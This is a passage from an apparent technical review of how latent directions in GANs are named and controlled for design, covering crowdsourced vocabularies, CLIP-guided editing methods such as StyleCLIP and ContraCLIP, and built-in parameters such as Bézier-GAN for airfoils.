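The name calculated for a direction may not fit it. To test this, Schwettmann and colleagues showed people a new image, four altered versions of it and one word, and asked which version matched the word. One version was altered along that word's direction and the other three along the directions for other words, picked at random. Someone guessing would be right a quarter of the time. For each word, they used three new starting images and asked five people about each.

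They ran the test in three forms. The simplest used a new starting image of the same scene type they had built the vocabulary from. In another, they tested a vocabulary built from one scene type, such as kitchens, on one of the other three. In the last, they averaged the directions for two words and asked people to find the image that showed both. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Test | Kitchen | Lake | Medina | Cottage | Average |
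|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New starting image | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| New scene type | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Two words combined | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

A score of 0.66 means that people recognised the change about 55% of the time, assuming they guessed at random when they didn't recognise it. That is good for words that nobody chose in advance, and people beat chance on 94% of the words. The test checks whether the name fits, but it is a weak check for entanglement. The wrong answers usually show something quite different, so a "snow" direction that also darkened the sky would still pass.

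With the same correction, recognition on new scene types is about 19%. Some failures are expected, since a model trained without images of appliances beside a lake has no good way to add them. Words that viewers had used for both scene types transferred better, though some of these also failed. Snow could even be added to the medina, where no training photograph showed any. Schwettmann and colleagues write that people still recognised the concept "a majority of the time". That is true of some individual words but not of the average, which was 0.39, and no scene type scored above 0.43. This suggests that a fashion designer who built a vocabulary from dresses may need to rebuild it for coats.

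The average score for combined words was 0.44. Two of the three wrong answers contained one of the two right words, so a person who reliably recognised only one word could narrow the choice to two images and score 0.5. The score may be low partly because averaging two directions halves the step along each, which makes both changes fainter. When people chose wrongly, they tended to choose an image with one word right. It made little difference whether viewers had ever used the two words together. They had never used "purple" and "people" together, but combining them produced a crowded purple medina.

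### Colour works better than form

Average scores differed widely between kinds of word. Schwettmann and colleagues sorted the most common words into objects, such as "tree" and "cabinet"; geometry, such as "angle" and "larger"; and attributes, meaning adjectives such as "blue" and "brighter". People scored 0.79 on attributes, 0.64 on objects and 0.47 on geometry for the 20 most common words in each scene type, tested on new starting images. All but one of these attributes describe colour or light. In kitchens, everyone recognised "blue", "brown" and "red", while "angle" scored 0.13, which is worse than guessing. For cottages, "smaller" scored 0.53 and "larger" 0.47.

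This is the opposite of what designers of form need. Recolouring a finished picture is easy in ordinary software, but changing the line of a shoulder or the curve of a car's roof is harder, so a good control would save the most work there.

Designers who shape surfaces also have a precise vocabulary for it, and nearly all of it is geometric. Podehl (2002), in *Terms and Measures for Styling Properties*, describes a European project in which stylists, surface designers and clay modellers from four countries agreed on a working list of terms. To "put on more crown" is to raise a convex curve while its ends stay where they are. "Acceleration" is the rate at which a curve tightens, and a "lead-in" is the gradual transition from a nearly flat line into a tight radius. Podehl proposes a simple measure for most of the terms. For "tension", for example, the measure is

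$$\text{tension} = \frac{k_{max} - k_{min}}{k_{avg}}$$

where $k$ is the curvature at each point along the curve. These measures can tell a designer which of two curves has more tension, though a value of 0.8 does not mean twice as much as 0.4.

The choice of words may partly explain the low score for geometry. Schwettmann and colleagues repeated the test with a linear support vector machine in place of people. For each common word, they trained it to distinguish images altered along that word's direction from images altered along others. It scored 0.83 on attributes and 0.72 on geometry, where guessing gives 0.5, so the gap was much narrower than for people. The geometric directions therefore seem to have fairly consistent effects, but a word like "angle" doesn't specify which change to look for. Schwettmann and colleagues make a similar point about "space", which could describe many different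 changes. A far more specific term, like "crown", might do better, but nobody seems to have tried it in a GAN. Scenes may also be a poor guide here, because much of their geometry comes from the position of the camera, which hardly varies in a set of product photographs.

### What the agreement scores can show

Layer-selective directions take effort to compute, so Schwettmann and colleagues also checked whether they were easier to describe consistently than other directions. They collected ten descriptions for each of 600 layer-selective directions, 600 GANSpace directions and 600 random ones. People used 3,156 distinct words for the layer-selective directions, 2,975 for the GANSpace directions and 2,316 for the random ones.

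Schwettmann and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to score how similar two texts are in meaning. The layer-selective directions scored 0.393, the random ones 0.375 and GANSpace 0.343. On BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, the layer-selective directions came last. They conclude that people described the layer-selective directions in more varied words but with more similar meanings.

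The scores do support the order, with layer-selective directions ahead of random ones and GANSpace last. Whether a lead of 0.018 over random directions is large or trivial is another matter. In *BERTScore* (2019), which introduced the measure, its developers note that scores fall in a narrow band in practice. To make them easier to read, they suggest rescaling each score $R$ against a floor $b$, the average score of randomly paired sentences:

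$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - b}{1 - b}$$

Even this floor may be too low for image descriptions. Ten people who look at kitchens will all write about kitchens, so their sentences will resemble each other even if each person saw a different change. *RECOM* (2026), a study of automatic scoring for answers to Reddit questions, found that randomly mismatched answers had a raw score of 84.2%, close to the 85.3% to 86.6% for real answers. After rescaling, the mismatched answers still scored 13.8%, against 19.8% to 26.6% for the real ones. The equivalent baseline here would be the score for descriptions of two different directions in the same type of scene. Schwettmann and colleagues do not report one, so we can't tell from their scores how much their viewers agreed, only that they agreed slightly more in one case than in another.

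It is also odd that random directions beat GANSpace. Perhaps people find it easy to agree about a change that affects the whole picture. Agreement isn't the final goal, though, and a better comparison would have built a vocabulary from each of the three sets and run the four-image test on all of them. The 0.66 is for layer-selective directions alone, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

### Crowdworkers' words and designers' words

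Researchers have used crowds to build vocabularies for images since before GANs were common. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016), a survey, describes projects that collected terms by asking people to list the differences between images. It argues that a person should take part at some stage, since the words have to make sense to people. In *A Crowdsourcing Procedure for the Discovery of Non-Obvious Attributes of Social Image* (2014), researchers asked workers to imagine that they were opening a small clothes shop. The workers looked at three photographs of outfits, ignoring the background and the model as instructed, and explained whether and why one outfit differed from the other two. The researchers drew the attributes from these explanations. Comparing outfits this way is much closer to a designer's task than describing how a scene has changed.

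Still, the workers were not designers, and designers use words that a crowd is unlikely to produce. Hull and Browne's *A is for…a comprehensive glossary of automotive design terms* lists terms such as "tumblehome", the inward lean of a car's sides towards the roof. If none of the workers has heard of tumblehome, collecting more descriptions from them at six cents each will not yield a direction for it.

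Designers and other people also use the same word differently, and this problem is harder to spot. Hsu, Chuang and Chang (2000), in *A semantic differential study of designers' and users' product form perception*, asked 20 designers and 20 users to rate the same 24 telephones on 14 pairs of words, such as "traditional" and "modern", using a nine-point scale. The telephones' average ratings for "modern" spanned 5.8 points among designers and 3.8 among users, so the users saw less difference between the forms. How "mature" a telephone looked correlated strongly with how much designers liked it (0.84), but only weakly with how much users liked it (0.16). For one telephone that designers loved and users did not, the two groups' ratings differed significantly on 10 of the 14 pairs.

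Architects and other people can also differ in what buildings mean to them. *Architects Predict Lay Evaluations of Large Contemporary Buildings* cites a 1969 study by Hershberger in which the two groups differed on 53 of 125 comparisons. Designers also differ among themselves. In *Sculptors, Architects, and Painters Conceive of Depicted Spaces Differently*, architects often described space in terms of its boundaries, while painters and sculptors spoke of it more abstractly. Names that one profession chooses for the directions might therefore confuse people in another.

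The crowd's words are still useful to a designer. If a brief asks for a jacket that customers will find rugged, the designer needs to know what customers mean by "rugged". Hsu and colleagues argue that users' preferences should come before designers' in product design. But a designer who wants to control the shape of the jacket needs the terms used in the trade.

The method can be used to build a vocabulary for a particular group of observers, such as experts in some area, because the regression works on any set of described directions. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest this in the notes to their published code. The main obstacle is the cost of the experts' time. At six cents each, 5,120 descriptions cost about $307. If a designer took a minute over each description, the 1,280 needed for a single type of garment would take about 21 hours. A fashion house could share that work among a team,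 provided its members use words in the same way.

No vocabulary will cover every change. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PolyGandr*, point out that people may recognise a variation they want in an example without knowing how to put it into words. They conclude that a designer should be able to set a direction by choosing contrasting examples, without naming it.

### Later tests of people's words

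The only repeat of the four-image test so far seems to be Schwettmann and colleagues' own, on a BigGAN trained on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled photographs. People chose the right image 61.1% of the time for barns and 61.6% for lakes, a little below the main result. Colours again did well, while "leaf" and "roof" did no better than chance. Viewers used only 867 distinct terms for these lakes, compared with 1,167 for the lakes of the Places model. Schwettmann and colleagues suspect that the ImageNet model learned from fewer pictures of lakes and so makes less varied ones. If so, counting the distinct words people use could help a designer judge which of two models makes more varied images.

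The closest independent evidence is in *Explaining in Style* (2021), which trained a StyleGAN together with a classifier and looked for the style parameters that most affect the classifier's decision. People watched animations that each changed one style parameter and described the change in one to four words. For the parameter that most affected whether a face looked old, everyone wrote "glasses". For all but one of the parameters, everyone's descriptions had a word in common. The same was true of fewer than half the parameters chosen from an ordinary StyleGAN with Wu and colleagues' method.

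These results are better than anything in the BigGAN work, but they cover only a few of the strongest controls, for faces and for cats and dogs. The researchers picked those subjects because most people know them well and would probably describe them in similar words. They didn't test whether someone who reads the word can then pick out the right image, which is what a designer with a labelled slider has to do.

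Other researchers have continued to ask people about directions without asking them to name the directions. For *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023), 16 assessors with backgrounds in computer vision marked whether each direction had a smooth, consistent and easily interpreted effect. Two assessors could agree that a direction met all these criteria and still name it differently. The user studies in *SliderSpace* (2025) compared how varied and useful the resulting images were.

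One reason for the change is that naming takes a lot of work. *SCALEX* (2025) criticises methods that rely on manual inspection to interpret directions, because they are hard to apply on a large scale. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) breaks down what a vision model represents into 8,192 concepts and uses software to name them. People still write labels of one or two words, but only to check the software's choices. Their labels matched the software's names significantly better than they matched random names, which is a much easier standard to meet than the four-image test.

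## The view that language models can supply the words

Schwettmann and colleagues needed 5,120 descriptions from paid workers to name the directions of one model. Others argue that a model trained on the web's hundreds of millions of images paired with text can do the naming. Without new labels, it can turn a phrase into a direction or describe a direction that software has already found. A designer could type "balloon sleeves" into such a system even if no classifier for them exists and no crowdworker has mentioned them.

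Designers could use this kind of model to search the latent space for an image that fits a phrase, to edit an image they already have, or to get a written description of an image or a change. A search only needs to produce one good match, while an edit must also leave the rest of the design unchanged, and a description must be true and specific enough to act on.

### How CLIP scores an image against a text

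Most of these systems rely on CLIP, a pair of networks that place images and texts in the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million images paired with text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover many subjects, they used 500,000 search queries, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each.

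One network turns an image into a list of numbers $i$, and the other turns a text into a list $t$ of the same length, which is 512 in the versions that most GAN researchers used. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$s = \frac{t \cdot i}{\|t\| \, \|i\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. At each training step the software scores every image in a set of 32,768 image-text pairs against every text, which makes over a billion combinations. Training raises the scores of the true pairs and lowers the rest.

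Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned far more slowly than CLIP. *Generative Models* (2026) points out that CLIP's only supervision is which text belongs to which image. This probably matters for design, because if captions of dresses seldom mention how a sleeve joins the shoulder, training puts little pressure on the networks to encode it.

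CLIP can sort images into categories without labelled examples. The user scores a picture against "a photo of a skirt" and "a photo of a dress" and picks the phrase with the higher score. On ImageNet, this method matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using the 1.28 million labelled pictures used to train ResNet-50. CLIP can therefore score a GAN's images against any phrase, which replaces the classifier that InterFaceGAN needs.

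### Searching by text

The simplest use is to look for the code whose image scores highest against a text $T$:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; s(T, G(z))$$

Galatolo, Cimino and Vaglini (2021), in *Generating images from caption and vice versa via CLIP-Guided Generative Latent Space*, searched for latent codes whose images match a caption. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best codes. A search ran for 500 generations and took five to ten minutes. Judging the results by eye, they found that models of faces, cars and churches gave relevant images when the text matched the model's subject.

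Results were stranger when the text described something the model doesn't generate. For "the face of a blonde girl with glasses", a church model produced a building whose two windows resembled a face with glasses. For "a blue car in the snow", a face model produced a man in a blue sweater in the snow. A designer who searched a dress model for a trench coat would probably get the most coat-like dress, with no warning that the model can't make coats. The search also gives the designer only an image, with no control for changing it.

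### StyleCLIP: from a phrase to style parameters

In *StyleCLIP*, Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried three ways of using CLIP to edit StyleGAN images. The first is an optimiser that adjusts one image's latent code to raise the image's CLIP score against a phrase, with penalties for moving far from the original code and for changing the person's identity. A face-recognition network measures identity, but there is no equally ready-made measure of whether a jacket is still the same jacket.

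The second, a mapper, is a small network trained for one phrase. It takes in the code of any image and produces a step to add to it. The third computes one global direction per phrase, in the style parameters, and applies it to every image. Patashnik and colleagues timed them on a single consumer graphics card:

| Method | Preparation | Time per edit | Same step for every image |
|---|---|---|---|
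| Optimiser | none | 98 seconds | no |
| Mapper | 10 to 12 hours per phrase | 75 milliseconds | no |
| Global direction | 4 hours, once | 72 milliseconds | yes |

The mapper produced similar steps for different faces, though it could in principle have produced a quite different step for each. Across eight phrases, the average cosine similarity between these steps ranged from 0.73 ("purple hair") to 0.84 ("curly"). This similarity is the main argument for using one direction per phrase.

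The global method works as follows:

1. For each style channel $c$, generate 100 pairs of images, one with the channel raised by five standard deviations and one with it lowered by as much. Encode them all with CLIP and average the differences to get $\Delta i_c$, the channel's effect in CLIP space. This is the four-hour preparation.
2. Write the wanted attribute and a neutral counterpart, such as "a sports car" and "a car". Put each into 80 sentence templates, such as "a cropped photo of the …", encode the sentences and average them. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the text direction $\Delta t$.
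3. Compute $r_c = \Delta i_c \cdot \Delta t$ for each channel. A large value means that the channel changes images in the way that the phrase changes the text.
4. Set to zero every channel where $r_c$ lies between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. The remaining values form the direction $\Delta s$.
5. Generate $G(s + \alpha \Delta s)$, where $s$ now stands for the style parameters of the image to be edited.

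The method assumes that a change in meaning corresponds to roughly the same direction in CLIP's text embeddings as in its image embeddings. Patashnik and colleagues expect this to hold only in regions of the embedding space that training covered well.

Suppose a dress model has three channels, and comparing "a dress with long sleeves" with "a dress" gives $r_c$ values of 0.30 for sleeve length, 0.12 for floral print and 0.02 for the background. With $\beta = 0.2$ the direction is $(0.30, 0, 0)$, and only the sleeves change. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is $(0.30, 0.12, 0)$, and the print changes too. In Patashnik and colleagues' face model, a high $\beta$ for "grey hair" changed only the hair, while a lower one also added wrinkles and changed the face shape. Users may want a low $\beta$ for attributes like age or "relaxed fit" that need several channels at once.

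The evidence for StyleCLIP consists largely of example images. Patashnik and colleagues compared the global directions with older methods on gender, grey hair and lipstick, the only attributes that all the methods could handle. GANSpace also changed skin colour and lighting, and InterFaceGAN could change the person's identity. StyleCLIP did about as well as Wu and colleagues' hand-picked single channels. The mapper worked better for a specific identity such as "Trump", while the global direction worked better for simple attributes such as "without wrinkles". Some larger changes failed, such as turning tigers into wolves, although tigers turned easily into lions.

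*StyleCLIP* requires the user to find a neutral text, which *Robust Text-driven Image Editing Method that Adaptively Explores Directions in Latent Spaces* (2023) lists as a limitation. "A car" is an obvious neutral text for "a sports car", but the choice for "festive" is less obvious, and different choices give different directions. *StyleMC* (2021) avoids the need for a neutral text by learning a direction for each phrase from a batch of 128 random images.

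In *CLIP2GAN*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer network, without using any text, to turn CLIP's encoding of a face into a StyleGAN code that reproduces the face. They then replaced CLIP's image encoder with its text encoder, which should work because CLIP places matching images and texts close together. To edit a face, the user encodes a word for an attribute such as age or hair colour and adds the resulting vector to the face's code.

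Twenty people compared edits of celebrity faces by four methods. They judged CLIP2GAN's edits the most accurate 45% of the time and the most realistic 52% of the time, against 28.5% and 21.5% for StyleCLIP's. Wang and colleagues also report a much better Fréchet inception distance for generating faces from text, 34 against 102, but Patashnik and colleagues had designed StyleCLIP for editing. The more useful finding for designers is that rebuilding faces from CLIP's 512 numbers lost hair detail, skin texture and background. Wang and colleagues restored realism with added noise and a discriminator, which supply plausible detail but cannot recover the original. The same process would probably lose the details of a fabric's weave.

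### CLIP2StyleGAN: from a direction to a word

StyleCLIP needs a user who already has a phrase in mind. Femiani, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP2StyleGAN*, wanted software to propose both the direction and its name:

1. Encode a large set of images with CLIP, such as 70,000 photographs of faces, and subtract the average. The average encodes what all the images share, and its closest words were ones like "person" and "headshot".
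2. Apply PCA to the result to get candidate directions in CLIP space.
3. For each direction, set aside the images that do not lean towards it at all. Of the others, take the 100 that lean furthest as positive examples and the 100 that lean least as negative ones.
4. Search CLIP's list of word fragments for a mixture whose encoding, after a prefix such as "a picture of a", comes close to the average positive example. A penalty favours mixtures of few words. The search takes under a minute.
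5. If the best words differ in meaning, split the direction. The strongest direction for faces came out as "kids" and "smile" together, and became two.
6. Find StyleGAN codes for the positive and negative examples and derive the edit direction from them as InterFaceGAN does.

Femiani and colleagues tested the splitting step with CLIP. Before the split, CLIP gave the images for the combined direction a score of 0.33 for "kids" and 0.66 for "smile". After the split, the images for each part scored 0.99 for that part's word. But CLIP had also supplied the words, so the scores mainly show that the procedure is self-consistent.

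The study with people is better evidence. Femiani and colleagues made 342 before-and-after image pairs with six of their directions, and asked three crowdworkers per pair for three English words that described the difference. The workers saw StyleGAN's pictures, not CLIP's scores, so their answers test the label against the GAN's own output. The share of words consistent with the label ranged from 63% for "female, women" to 88% for "laugh, teeth, smile". For "frames, glasses" it was 75%, and all of those workers wrote simply "glasses".

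These figures depend on what counts as consistent, which Femiani and colleagues decided by hand. They accepted "gender" as a match for "female" and "age" as a match for "youth, children". For the second direction, a quarter of the words were "mouth", which suggests that some of the smile remained after the split. The sample is also small, with six directions that the researchers chose from a longer list.

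### ContraCLIP: a path between two sentences

In *ContraCLIP*, Tzelepis, Oldfield and colleagues (2022) objected that StyleCLIP compares the edited image with the phrase and ignores the original image's position in CLIP space. This makes edits abrupt and soon leads to poor images. The objection is fair for StyleCLIP's optimiser and mapper, but less so for its global directions, which already compare changes in images with changes in text.

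In ContraCLIP the user writes both ends of a scale, such as "a picture of a shaved man" and "a picture of a man with a beard". CLIP's text network encodes them as two points, $s^-$ and $s^+$. The method then defines a landscape over CLIP space, with a hill at one sentence and a hollow at the other:

$$f(s) = e^{-\gamma \|s - s^+\|^2} - e^{-\gamma \|s - s^-\|^2}$$

Each image should change in the uphill direction at its position. Suppose the space has two dimensions, with "short sleeves" at $(0,0)$, "long sleeves" at $(1,0)$, and $\gamma = 0.693$. For an image at $(0,0)$, the uphill direction is $(0.693, 0)$, straight towards "long sleeves". For an image at $(1,1)$, it is $(0.347, -0.347)$, a diagonal. A fixed direction from short to long would move both images the same way.

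The second half of the method is a set of curved paths in the GAN's latent space, one per pair of sentences, like those Tzelepis had used in WarpedGANSpace. Training moves a code along each path, encodes the images before and after with CLIP, and adjusts the path until the change in encoding follows the uphill direction for its pair of sentences. The GAN does not change and need not be a StyleGAN.

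Tzelepis and colleagues tested the method mostly on faces. When they changed facial expression, a face-recognition network scored the likeness between the original and edited faces at 0.83, against 0.35 for StyleCLIP and 0.23 for GANSpace. The edits also correlated less with attributes that should have stayed the same. The correlation with age was 0.12, against 0.73 for StyleCLIP, and the correlation with hair was 0.26, against 0.93. In another test, with ten pairs of sentences and 100 faces, average likeness ranged from 0.87 to 0.96, against 0.51 to 0.64 for paths trained on single phrases.

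The likeness score needs some caution, because an edit that barely changed the face would score best. The pictures partly ease this concern, since paths could reach a length of about 29 before serious flaws appeared, whereas straight text directions caused heavy distortion at about 11. The evidence for cars, cats and dogs is limited to example images. Opposed pairs would suit designers, who already rate products on scales such as "traditional" to "modern", but nobody seems to have measured how well these pairs work for products.

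### Describing an image or a change in words

Galatolo and colleagues also ran their search in reverse, using the language model GPT-2 to write candidate texts and looking for the one that scored highest against a given picture. For a picture of a dog lying on the ground, the search returned "a dog that has a high fatality rate". Later work uses multimodal language models, which take in images and answer in sentences.

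*LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses such models to describe what a single latent variable does. The software changes the variable in steps, generates a row of images, and asks for the pattern of change in one sentence, or "No clear explanation" if there is none. It then makes a second row in which another variable also differs, and tells the model that both rows show the same change. This helps rule out descriptions of incidental changes in the first row. The software collects several answers, measures how similar they are, and reports that there is no clear explanation if they differ too much.

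Zhu and colleagues compared the language model's sentences with three human annotators' descriptions of the same images. With GPT-4o, then a leading model, the BLEU score for a model of animal faces rose from 3.1 with a plain prompt to 25.9 with the full method. Leaving out the prompt about the two rows cut the score to 2.1, so most of the gain came from showing GPT-4o the right comparison. It is hard to tell how good a score of 25.9 is, because two people describing the same change would choose different words. The option to decline is valuable, but Zhu and colleagues set the cut-off using the same datasets on which they report results. They tested variational autoencoders, another kind of generator with a latent code, and diffusion models, but not GANs.

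Tang, Lagzian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders*, describe whole images instead. They trained 250 small networks on encodings of images with captions, and allowed only 32 of the 15,000 units in each to be active at once, which tends to make each unit respond to one kind of content. A multimodal model then summarised what the images that strongly activate each unit have in common. After discarding units whose descriptions were less than 80% accurate, they had 5,309 named patterns, of which a typical image activates 15 to 30.

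Four annotators each judged 2,790 description-image pairs and found that 93% matched. Many of the descriptions are broad enough to pass this test easily. For example, "Depiction of human figures and interactions in various settings" fits many pictures. Schwettmann and colleagues' four-image test would be harder to pass. For a version trained on chest X-rays, with terms such as "bibasilar atelectasis", radiologists agreed with only 74%. That figure is probably the better guide to how well machine descriptions would handle designers' trade vocabulary.

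The same study tested whether the patterns could detect physical errors, such as impossible joints, in generated images. The patterns were right 76.6% of the time, GPT-4o 72.3%, and five other models at most 35%. But 2,522 of the 3,410 test images contained an error, so reporting an error every time would have been right 74% of the time. A designer could not rely on such descriptions to notice that a chair would fall over.

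### Whether the label describes the GAN

Every name in these systems comes from a second model with its own vocabulary and errors. A high score means that CLIP places the image near the phrase in its embedding space, which doesn't guarantee that the image shows what the phrase means.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, showed that an image's score for a caption can rise without the image matching the caption any better. They started from a BigGAN image of a dog and adjusted its code to raise the score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed a dog, in slightly different colours. They also raised a photograph's score sharply with pixel changes so small that it looked almost identical.

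To counter this, they average the score over copies of the image with random changes of colour, position and size, and with pieces cut out. A trick that works on one exact picture rarely works on all the copies, and with the averaged score the same search turned the dog into a white cat. Another remedy is to align the change between two images with the change between two texts, as StyleCLIP's global directions and ContraCLIP do. According to *Towards Counterfactual Image Manipulation via CLIP* (2022), this avoids such false matches. The global directions also average each channel's effect over 100 pairs of images, so a quirk of one picture has little influence. For edits that miss part of the phrase, *No Token Left Behind* (2022) adds a term to the search that makes CLIP's score depend on every meaningful word.

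These remedies reduce the problem but don't remove it. *FoCLIP* (2025) describes a way to alter images that raises their CLIP scores by 27% on average while keeping them visually appealing. High scores can also be uninformative in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues found that the image generators they compared all had average scores between 0.269 and 0.285, although the quality of their images differed substantially.

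Even a correct label can describe a change that the GAN does not make. Femiani and colleagues ran PCA on CLIP's encodings of real faces and again on faces from a StyleGAN trained on them. The strongest directions in the two sets were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.988, but the last ones were nearly unrelated, at 0.050. They concluded that the later directions from photographs cannot be used as edits in the model. A fashion house that derived its labels from catalogue photographs might therefore get sliders for differences that its generator never learned.

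The vocabulary is a separate problem. For some portraits of men, "csgo", the name of a video game, scored higher than "male". One of the first 20 directions was labelled with a mixture of Asian nationalities and the words "developer", "volunteer" and "engineer", and others were labelled with slurs. Femiani and colleagues removed offensive labels by hand, and judged that this way of labelling would be unusable for portraits without heavy filtering. Fashion photographs often show people, so a fashion designer would face the same problem. Averaging over 100 images makes odd labels less likely, but it would not correct a bias found throughout CLIP's training data.

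Femiani and colleagues' study with crowdworkers, which covers six directions for faces, is the most direct reply, because people who look at the GAN's own images can catch all of these failures. A user who types a trade word like "tumblehome" will always get some direction back, whether or not CLIP learned what the word looks like. Designers can check part of this beforehand. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) trains a decoder that turns CLIP's encoding of a picture back into many different pictures. CLIP disregards whatever varies between them. If a designer encoded a photograph of a jacket and the lapels came back different every time, a phrase about lapels would be unlikely to give a reliable control.

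## The view that readable parameters should be built in from the start

Crowdworkers and CLIP both supply names for the latent space of a generator that has already been trained. Some engineering designers would rather change the training, so that the generator's inputs are few, ordered by importance and meaningful from the start. An engineer could then use the generator like any other parametric model, in which a short list of numbers defines a shape.

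Supporters of this view mainly want to reduce the computation needed to test designs. To improve a wing section, software proposes a shape, simulates the airflow around it and tries again. When the simulator can't calculate which way to change the shape, the number of simulations can grow exponentially with the number of design variables. Engineers can already describe shapes with hand-made parameters, such as the control points of a curve. But in *Airfoil Design Parameterization and Optimization using Bézier Generative Adversarial Networks*, Chen, Chiu and Fuge (2020) argue that engineers have to guess a range for each parameter and usually end up with more parameters than the variety of real shapes requires. Most combinations of values also give invalid shapes, such as outlines that cross themselves, and the software wastes simulations on them.

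### How InfoGAN ties a code to a visible change

InfoGAN, a GAN variant from 2016, splits the generator's input into a short latent code $c$, meant for the main differences between designs, and a noise vector $z$ for everything else. The output is $x = G(c, z)$. A third network, $Q$, receives only the finished design and estimates which $c$ produced it. The training objective is

$$\min_{G,Q} \max_D \; V(D,G) - \lambda L_I, \qquad L_I = \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c|x)] + H(c)$$

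Here $V$ is the ordinary GAN objective and $\lambda$ is a weight. $Q(c|x)$ is the probability that $Q$ assigns to the true code after receiving the design. The entropy $H(c)$ measures how uncertain the code is beforehand. The codes come from a fixed distribution, so $H(c)$ is constant, and training can raise $L_I$ only by making the code easier to recover from the design. $L_I$ is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the design, or how much the design reveals about the code.

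Suppose $c$ is a single switch with two equally likely settings, so that $H(c) = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the switch has no effect on the shape, the best $Q$ can do is give each setting a probability of 0.5, and $L_I = \log 0.5 + \log 2 = 0$. If one setting makes thin wing sections and the other thick ones, $Q$ might give the right setting a probability of 0.9 every time, and $L_I$ rises to $-0.11 + 0.69$, or about 0.59. Training changes the generator's weights along with $Q$'s, so it pushes the generator towards shapes on which the switch has a visible effect. Voynov and Babenko's reconstructor works on a similar principle, but they kept the generator fixed, so they could only look for effects the generator already had.

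### Bézier-GAN: eight numbers for an airfoil

Chen and colleagues trained Bézier-GAN on about 1,600 real airfoils (cross-sections of wings or blades) for uses from model aircraft to jet transports and wind turbines. The model outputs the control points and weights of a Bézier curve, the kind of smooth curve used in drawing software, and a final layer calculates points along it. An ordinary InfoGAN would output the points directly, which tends to give a rough outline. Bézier-GAN produced smooth, realistic airfoils after far less training than an InfoGAN did.

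In a version with three code variables, changing the code altered the airfoil's thickness and its camber, which is how strongly the line midway between the upper and lower surfaces curves. Changing the noise while holding the code fixed made only small differences. Engineers would recognise thickness and camber. According to Wei, Dufour and colleagues (2026), in *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model*, families of airfoils based on them date from the 1930s. But Chen and colleagues drew their conclusion from grids of generated shapes and did not ask engineers to predict what any variable would do. They say that the three variables together capture thickness and camber, not that each feature has its own variable.

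Bézier-GAN was trained with two to ten code variables to find out how short the code could be. The match between generated and real airfoils stopped improving significantly at eight. Singular value decomposition, a linear method closely related to PCA, also needed only eight or nine variables and reproduced the real airfoils more closely, partly because its best fit can be computed exactly. But Bézier-GAN's random samples all looked realistic, while the other methods produced many invalid shapes.

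This made the search for a good design faster. Chen and colleagues looked for the airfoil with the highest ratio of lift to drag, using eight code variables and ten noise variables. The search first varied only the code, with the noise held at its average, and then adjusted all 18 variables near the best result. It needed an average of 200 simulations over ten runs to reach a ratio that took the other methods at least 500. Codes with more than eight variables slowed the search. Chen and colleagues used a simple, fast simulator and two-dimensional shapes. They expected a similar benefit with better simulators but had not tested this.

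### Why an independent variable may have no name

None of these gains depend on a person understanding the variables, because the search software can use them without names. The InfoGAN objective also does not guarantee that each variable will match a property a person could name. It rewards variables that $Q$ can recover, and $Q$ can recover a mixture of thickness and camber as easily as thickness alone.

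Suppose that thickness and camber vary independently among the training airfoils, that each follows a normal distribution on a suitable scale, and that the two code variables do too. One possible generator uses $c_1$ for thickness and $c_2$ for camber. Another combines them:

$$\text{thickness} = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \text{camber} = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both generators make the same airfoils equally often, and $Q$ can recover the code equally well from either, so training does not favour the first. The variables are statistically independent in both. But in the second generator, raising $c_1$ by 1 raises thickness and camber by 0.71 each, and engineers would have no name for either variable. A theorem about learning separate factors without labels extends this argument well beyond airfoils.

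Chen and colleagues also point out that InfoGAN's variables, unlike PCA's directions, are not perpendicular to each other and have no order. In 2020 they knew of no deep generative model that ranked its variables as PCA ranks its directions. Bézier-GAN has only two levels, with the code above the noise.

In *Separable Shape Tensors for Aerodynamic Design* (2022), Grey, Doronina and Glaws add that the random starting point of training strongly influences what a GAN's variables do. A firm that retrained its model on new data might therefore find that the variable it had labelled "thickness" now did something else. Their own method has no neural network. They write an airfoil as a table $X$ with one row for each point on the outline, and after centring it they split it into two factors:

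$$X = \tilde{X} M$$

$M$ is a two-by-two matrix that contains all the stretching, shearing and rotation, and $\tilde{X}$ contains the finer undulations. Multiplying $M$ by a matrix with 1 and 1.1 on its diagonal raises every height by 10%, which makes the airfoil proportionally thicker and more cambered without changing $\tilde{X}$. Designers often have to keep a blade's scale and twist fixed for structural or legal reasons, and they can do so by fixing $M$ and exploring $\tilde{X}$ alone.

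The names in $M$ are reliable because they come from mathematical definitions, which retraining cannot change. But this works for only a few parameters. The variables that control $\tilde{X}$ come from an extension of PCA, so they have no names, and large changes to them can make the outline cross itself.

### Faster searches with unexplained variables

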